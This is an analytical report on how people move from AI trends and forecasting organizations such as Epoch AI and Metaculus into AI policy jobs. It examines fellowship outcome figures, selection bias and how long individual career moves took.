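Some fellowships exist specifically to move people into AI policy, and they publish more about their alumni than trends organizations do.

GovAI's Seasonal Fellowship is a three-month research post. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows in 2025, although the director's introduction gives 74. GovAI calls 81 an increase of 125%, which implies 36 in 2024. By these counts, it accepted about 0.4% of applications in both years, a far smaller share than AI Impacts accepted in 2022. Some people probably applied to more than one intake, so the odds per person were somewhat better.

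About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety outside governance. GovAI names some employers, including AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but doesn't give the split between government, think tanks and labs, or the number of alumni behind the 60%. That figure can't include the 2025 fellows, because none of them had been out for a year when GovAI wrote the report. Multiplying the 2024 odds of getting in by 60% gives about a 0.2% chance, or one in 450, that an application leads to a fellowship and then a longer-term AI governance job. That looks worse than the trends route, but the weaker applications that GovAI attracts could easily explain the gap.

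The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years, and pays their salaries. More than 80 fellows had started placements since 2022, and Horizon was preparing 35 more in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. Over 90% of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reposts Horizon's call for applicants. Horizon doesn't publish how many alumni that figure covers, when it asked them or how many chose each kind of employer.

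The definition has also changed. A year earlier, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* put the figure at 100%, but it counted alumni who went to graduate school. The later figure may be lower because it leaves them out, or because a larger group of alumni includes more people who changed their minds. GovAI's 60% is not comparable with Horizon's 100%, because GovAI counts graduate students among the 40% who have not settled in the field.

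Horizon also advertises a placement rate of nearly 100%, meaning that almost every fellow finds a host organization. The rate does not measure whether fellows get jobs afterward. A high rate is unsurprising, because hosts get a trained specialist whose salary Horizon pays.

ERA, a research fellowship that began in Cambridge, England, has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of them with their employers and gives no percentages for the rest.

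| Program | Fellows | Published outcome | When | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Seasonal Fellowship | 81 in 2025, about 36 in 2024 | About 60% in longer-term AI governance jobs | One year after the fellowship | Recent fellows |
| Horizon Fellowship | More than 80 placed by 2026 | Over 90% in full-time policy and government jobs | No date given | Current fellows, and perhaps people who left early |
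| ERA | More than 200 | 27 names with employers | No date given | About 170 people |

### Why a list of notable alumni is weaker

Of ERA's 27 listed alumni, four are at the British or American safety institute, ten are at think tanks or policy groups such as RAND, GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI, and none is at a frontier lab. The 14 at safety institutes, think tanks or policy groups make up 52% of the list, but ERA chose these alumni because they work on the risks of advanced AI, so the percentage mostly reflects that selection.

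If none of the other 170 or so works in government or policy research, the share for all 200 is 7%, and if all of them do, it is 94%. That range is almost useless to an applicant. A program that reported on its whole intake would have to count alumni who left the field, which would lower its figure, but the publisher of a list of names can drop those people or never update their entries. ERA's list still has one former fellow at GovAI, although a profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

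A percentage can also mislead if only some alumni reply. Suppose that 50 of 100 alumni answer a survey and 45 of them work in policy. The program could truthfully report that 90% of respondents work in policy, but the share of all 100 alumni could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey of the MATS research program's alumni, warns of "strong opt-in bias toward engaged alumni" and treats the answers as an upper limit on what the program achieves.

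*Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers about 650 people from several fellowships. It estimates that around 80% still work in AI safety, a broader field than policy, but calls this "more directional than a conclusion." It found that 11% of all fellows, and 20% of ERA's, did another fellowship afterward. Fellows on a second fellowship have stayed in the field but haven't yet found a permanent job in it.

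### How selection can produce a high rate

A program's success rate is the share of its fellows who would have gone into policy anyway plus whatever the program added, and only the total is visible.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 40 places, and 100 of them would work in policy whether or not they got in. If good interviewers pick 36 of the 40 fellows from those 100, the program can advertise a 90% success rate even if its training and placement change nothing. Only 64 of the 960 rejected applicants, or about 7%, go into policy. The program seems to have raised the chance from 7% to 90%, but all of the difference comes from whom the interviewers chose.

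Horizon selects fellows this way. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon has to choose fellows who would accept government pay over the long term. He also avoided paying fellows so much that the program would attract people who wouldn't take a government salary later. Selecting this way is a sensible use of donors' money, but it makes a high success rate likely before the training starts.

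Some fellows had already moved into policy work before their fellowship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 fellows, including two former USAID staff, a former White House official and a former British Treasury civil servant. Four had earlier been at GovAI. GovAI's part-time course on US policy is the clearest case, because it accepts only people who already work in government or at think tanks. Its graduates' jobs in policy would therefore not show that the course helped them enter the field.

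Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* found a similar pattern among 27 former chief AI officers of US agencies, for whom the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. They were much further along in their careers than most fellows.

### What comparison would separate the two

Fellows are best compared with finalists who did not become fellows. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) made this comparison in *Getting your foot in the door* for four US public-service fellowships, including the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows Program. They used public professional profiles to follow 2,141 people for up to 19 years. Their difference-in-differences method compares how much government employment rose in each group over the same period. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but not of a difference that would have grown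 without the fellowship.

Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship than finalists who were turned away. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years. However, 57% of those finalists worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. A good fellowship can therefore make a difference, but many people it turns away at the last stage may still enter government.

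If Horizon's finalists were similar, about 57 points of its figure of over 90% would be fellows who would have reached government anyway, and the program's effect would be about 33 points. This is a rough estimate, because the 57% covers any government job over several years and none of the four programs specialized in AI. The finalists may also have been a little less committed than the fellows, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

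In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, Founders Pledge judged it too early to measure the program's effect on careers. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Their accounts are some evidence, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and Founders Pledge interviewed no rejected applicants.

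A lottery among equally good finalists would answer the question better than interviews. To detect a difference between a 90% rate among fellows and a 60% rate among finalists who weren't selected, a program would need about 32 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Horizon's 35 fellows in 2026 would have been enough. Detecting a smaller difference, 60% versus 40%, would take about 97 people in each group, roughly the number of fellows GovAI expected to host in 2026. Without a lottery, either program could still look up what its rejected finalists did next. GovAI recently built its first full database of alumni careers, so adding finalists would take little extra work.

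### Fellowship, trends job or both

For someone who wants a policy job in Washington, the figures favor a fellowship like Horizon's, with moderate confidence. The placement is itself a policy job, most alumni stay, and the study by Linos and colleagues gives some reason to think that such programs cause part of the result. No trends organization has comparable evidence. The main gap is that Horizon doesn't publish how many people apply, so a fellowship could lead to better outcomes but be harder to get than a position at a trends organization.

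The case for GovAI's fellowship over a job in trends research is weaker. The fellowship is a much smaller commitment, at three months, and 60% is a good result, but the two routes have such different applicants that the calculations above can't be used to rank them. A trends job also pays for years rather than months and is worth having even if it doesn't lead to a move.

In theory, it makes sense to work at a trends organization first and then take a fellowship. Before he founded Horizon, Zwetsloot helped to recruit staff for CSET, and he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring people who knew the technology but had no policy experience was "really risky." It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon looks for subject expertise and doesn't require policy experience, so someone from Epoch AI would be a natural candidate. Applicants with less than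 about three years of relevant work and no PhD usually become junior fellows, who earn $78,000 a year and can only go to think tanks, whereas regular fellows earn $130,000 and can work in Congress or a federal agency.

Few people are known to have gone from a forecasting organization to a policy fellowship. Of the 27 IAPS fellows in 2025, only Brendan Halstead has a biography that names a forecasting organization, the AI Futures Project, where he was a MATS scholar. The employers of James Sanders and Robi Rahman mention no policy fellowship after their time at Epoch AI.

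## How long the moves took

The direct moves with usable dates took from about nine months to just over four years. Many people publicly named their next employer but didn't give the month they changed jobs, so most of the intervals below are ranges.

The last column shows the number of months from starting at the trends organization or forecasting platform to arriving at the destination. Where only a year or a period is known, it shows the shortest and longest possible intervals.

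| Person and route | Started | Left | Arrived | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct moves** | | | | |
| Dan Schwarz, Metaculus to FutureSearch | October 2022 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 10 |
| Lawrence Phillips, Metaculus to FutureSearch | Probably after July 2022 | By August 2023 | August 2023 | Probably 13 at most |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Epoch AI to Apollo Research | April 2022 | 2023 | 2023, by October | 9 to 18 |
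| Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI to Mechanize | April 2022 | About May 2025 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI to Mechanize | April 2022 to December 2023 | By April 23, 2025 | April 2025 | 16 to 36 |
| Ege Erdil, Epoch AI to Mechanize | April 2022 to August 2024 | About May 2025 | April 2025 | 8 to 36 |
| James Sanders, Epoch AI to CNAS | Probably 2024 or 2025 | By December 2025 | December 2025 | Probably under 24 |
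| Pablo Villalobos, Epoch AI to GovAI | April 2022 | August 2024 to March 2026 | Probably early 2026 | 45 to 50 |
| Robi Rahman, Epoch AI to MIRI | 2023 | By March 2026 | No date | Under 48 |
| **Indirect moves** | | | | |
| Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI to Google DeepMind | April 2022 | About May 2025 | August 2026 | 52 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts to OpenAI | No date | No date | 2022 | Unknown |
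| **Joint or minor roles, not counted as moves** | | | | |
| Lennart Heim, Epoch AI and then RAND | April 2022 | No date | January 2024 | 21 |
| Juan Cambeiro, Metaculus and then IFP | March 2020 | No date | June 2022 | 27 |
| Paul Christiano, AI Impacts and then the US AI Safety Institute | 2014 | No date | 2024 | About 10 years |

### Where the dates come from

Schwarz is the only person whose biography gives the month for every step. Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel Schwarz* lists him as chief technology officer of Metaculus from October 2022 to August 2023, the month he co-founded FutureSearch. Phillips has no published start date. In July 2022, Metaculus was advertising for someone to lead its AI forecasting, and *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting* (ChristianWilliams, 2022) shows that it was still recruiting for the team that October. If Phillips joined through that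 recruitment, he stayed 13 months at most.

For the Epoch AI founders, the table uses April 2022, the founding month given in Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. Some of the founders had already published a study of training compute earlier that year, so their work together began before the organization did. The same report counted 13 staff doing the work of nine full-time employees, so several of them were part-time. For any founder who worked part-time, April 2022 may not be the start of a main job.

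Barnett and Erdil were not founders of Epoch AI, so they must have joined later. An older version of the founding announcement, written before Heim went to RAND, lists Barnett as a staff researcher, and Erdil co-authored an Epoch AI report in August 2024. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* on April 23, 2025 that Barnett had already left, while Besiroglu and Erdil would remain "for another month or so." Two of Mechanize's three founders therefore announced their company while still working at Epoch AI.

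The dates for Sanders and Rahman are the least certain. CNAS announced Sanders's arrival but didn't say when he had started at Epoch AI. He probably joined after 2023, since Epoch AI named only David Owen and Rahman as new staff that year. Rahman was at Epoch AI by October 25, 2023, when he announced an expanded version of its database on the EA Forum. He could have moved to MIRI at almost any point in the next three years.

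### The median

The median time for the nine direct moves was between 9 months, if each took the shortest possible time, and 36 months, if each took the longest.

Four of the nine have much better dates: Schwarz, Hobbhahn, Besiroglu and Villalobos. Their median time was 23 to 27 months, or about two years. This is halfway between the second-shortest time, which is 10 to 18 months depending on when in 2023 Hobbhahn left, and the third, Besiroglu's 36 months. The times vary widely, with Villalobos taking at least four times as long as Schwarz.

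Two years is a poor guide to how long an ordinary employee's move would take, because three of the four people left to start something themselves. Villalobos, the only one who joined an existing employer, took longest. That doesn't show that being hired always takes longer than founding a company, since Sanders probably took less than two years to reach CNAS.

The intervals also leave out earlier experience. Besiroglu and Barnett had worked at Metaculus before they joined Epoch AI, so their time in forecasting and trends work was longer than the table shows. Schwarz spent ten months at Metaculus, but he had already spent years at Google, where he built an internal prediction market that grew to more than 15,000 users. So his case doesn't show that ten months on a forecasting platform will prepare someone to run a forecasting company.

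A median would not be useful for indirect moves. Besiroglu's move from Epoch AI to Google DeepMind took 52 months, including 16 at Mechanize. Kokotajlo's online profile lists his jobs in order but without dates.

### The people who haven't left

Jaime Sevilla, Anson Ho and Edu Roldán were still at Epoch AI in December 2026, 56 months after it began, so their full stays will be longer by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such observations censored. An average over only the people who have left is too low because it leaves out these three, who have stayed longest.

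The effect is large even in a group this small. The example below leaves out Heim, who held a joint role. It puts Hobbhahn's departure in the middle of the possible range and assumes that Villalobos went straight to GovAI in January 2026.

| Founder | Months at Epoch AI | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | 13 | Left |
| Tamay Besiroglu | 37 | Left |
| Pablo Villalobos | 45 | Left |
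| Jaime Sevilla | 56 so far | Still there |
| Anson Ho | 56 so far | Still there |
| Edu Roldán | 56 so far | Still there |

The three who left stayed for an average of (13 + 37 + 45) / 3 = 32 months. The standard correction adds up the months that all six have worked and divides by the number of departures:

average stay = (13 + 37 + 45 + 56 + 56 + 56) / 3 = 263 / 3 = 88 months

The typical stay appears to be less than three years counting only the founders who left, and more than seven counting those who stayed as well. The second figure assumes that the chance of leaving is the same every month, which is doubtful for founders. The median doesn't require that assumption. It is 37 months among the three founders who left, but at least 45 months for all six, because half of them were still there after 45 months.

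Depending on exactly when Hobbhahn and Villalobos left, the first method gives an average of 25 to 34 months and the second gives 81 to 90. The 88-month estimate is very rough because it is based on only three departures, and its 95% interval runs from 30 months to about 35 years.

The average stay among people who have left an organization also gradually rises as the organization ages. At the end of 2023, Hobbhahn was the only one of these six to have left Epoch AI, after about 13 months. After Besiroglu left, the average was 25 months, and with Villalobos it is 32. This rise didn't require anyone to change their plans, because early leavers could not have stayed longer than the organization had existed.

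The table of moves has the same problem, because it omits anyone who will leave Epoch AI for a think tank in 2028.

### How long hiring takes

Joining an existing employer adds a selection process, which the person usually goes through while still in the old job. This lengthens their stay at the trends organization without leaving a gap in their biography.

Fellowships publish the clearest timetables. Candidates for GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* submit a written application and take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those selected take a paid work test in August. Interviews and reference checks follow in September and decisions in October. The 12-week fellowship starts on January 18, 2027, about five months after the work test. Candidates can ask for a decision by a particular date, but the start date is fixed. Someone who wanted to leave Epoch AI after one year for a fellowship on this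 schedule would have to start applying about halfway through that year.

Hiring for an ordinary vacancy at a small organization can be faster. On July 10, 2022, *Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators for high-impact roles* (christian 2022) advertised several jobs, including chief technology officer. Schwarz started as chief technology officer in October, about three months later. That November, he wrote in *Metaculus has new software roles* (dschwarz 2022) that he had got the job partly because of the earlier post. He was moving into a forecasting platform, not out of one, but a move to a think tank of similar size might take about as long.

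The dated evidence on government posts consists of individual cases and eligibility rules. A researcher at Epoch AI in San Francisco who wanted an AISI job that needs security vetting would take far longer to meet the two-year UK residence rule than to go through recruitment. An appointment can also fail late in the process, as Collin Burns's did at CAISI.

Founding a company involves no vacancy or vetting, and the public part can be very quick. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil co-wrote an Epoch AI report published on March 21, 2025, and launched Mechanize 27 days later. The planning must have taken longer than that, because Barnett and colleagues named six investors on the day of the launch, including Patrick Collison and Nat Friedman. At least some of the fundraising must have happened while the founders were on Epoch AI's staff. A biography would leave this out, as it would the months a job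 applicant spends on work tests.

### Geoffrey Irving's two years in government

Irving isn't in the table because he came from Google DeepMind, not a trends organization. His case is still useful because he published the dates of his time in government himself, which few people at AISI have done.

In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute, and officially started in April 2024. He announced in May 2026 that he was leaving, 25 months after he started and 29 months after he left DeepMind. He spent the four months between the two jobs on family travel, walking around London and some mathematics, so the gap doesn't measure how long government hiring takes.

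At the start of those two years, Irving spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 80% on broader advice across most of AISI's research teams. In his first few days he helped word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, so it seems that an experienced researcher can be useful in government without spending years there first. Someone who arrived after two years at a trends organization might need longer.

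Other stays after a move were about as short. Heim was at RAND for two years and Nitarshan Rajkumar was at DSIT for 16 months. Kokotajlo spent 16 to 27 months at OpenAI, depending on when in 2022 he started. Villalobos's stay at GovAI may also be brief, because Fundit's *GovAI Research Scholar*, a copy of the call for applicants, describes the post as a one-year visiting position.

These figures have the same bias as the average for people who left Epoch AI, because they come mostly from people whose stints have ended. Nate Burnikell joined the British taskforce in 2023 and was still at AISI when he became its chief strategy officer in August 2026.

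### Openings or length of service

The Epoch AI founders all started together but have stayed for different lengths of time. Hobbhahn left within about a year and a half, Besiroglu after three years and Villalobos probably after nearly four, while three founders haven't left. If people left trends organizations after a certain time, once they had learned the job or wanted a change, the founders should have left at about the same time. Their departures fit better with people leaving whenever something suitable opens up.

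Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil left Epoch AI for Mechanize within a few weeks of each other, although Besiroglu had been there since it began and the other two had joined later. Schwarz and Phillips probably also left Metaculus at about the same time, since they went into business together in August 2023. If each joint departure counts as one decision, the nine direct moves came from only six decisions, at least two of which depended on colleagues having a plan.

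There is much less sign that new government institutes drew people away from these organizations. If they had, some moves should have followed the opening of the British institute in November 2023, but no one in the table made a direct move between October 2023 and April 2025, except possibly Rahman, whose move has no date. Heim went to RAND in January 2024, but from another policy group. The British institute may have opened too early to attract Epoch AI's staff, who had been at Epoch AI for little more than a year at most.

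The link with funding rounds is also weak, at least on the companies' side. FutureSearch's *Company* dates the seed round to November 2024, 15 months after the founding, while Lifeboat Foundation dates it to December and gives the amount as $5.79 million. Schwarz and Phillips didn't wait for that money. Mechanize had investors when it launched, but announced $9.1 million in funding a year later.

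Funding at the trends organization could also matter, since people may leave when a grant is about to end. In early 2023 Epoch AI was trying to raise $6.07 million to cover the two years to September 2025. The Mechanize founders left four or five months before that period ended, and Sanders had moved to CNAS by three months after it. The timing suggests a possible link, but Epoch AI was growing in 2025 and wasn't pushing people out for lack of money.

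Sanders's move better fits the explanation that a job opened at the destination, since CNAS hired him as part of an expansion. But his case is inconclusive because, without a start date at Epoch AI, it is unclear whether he had been there for three months or nearly two years.
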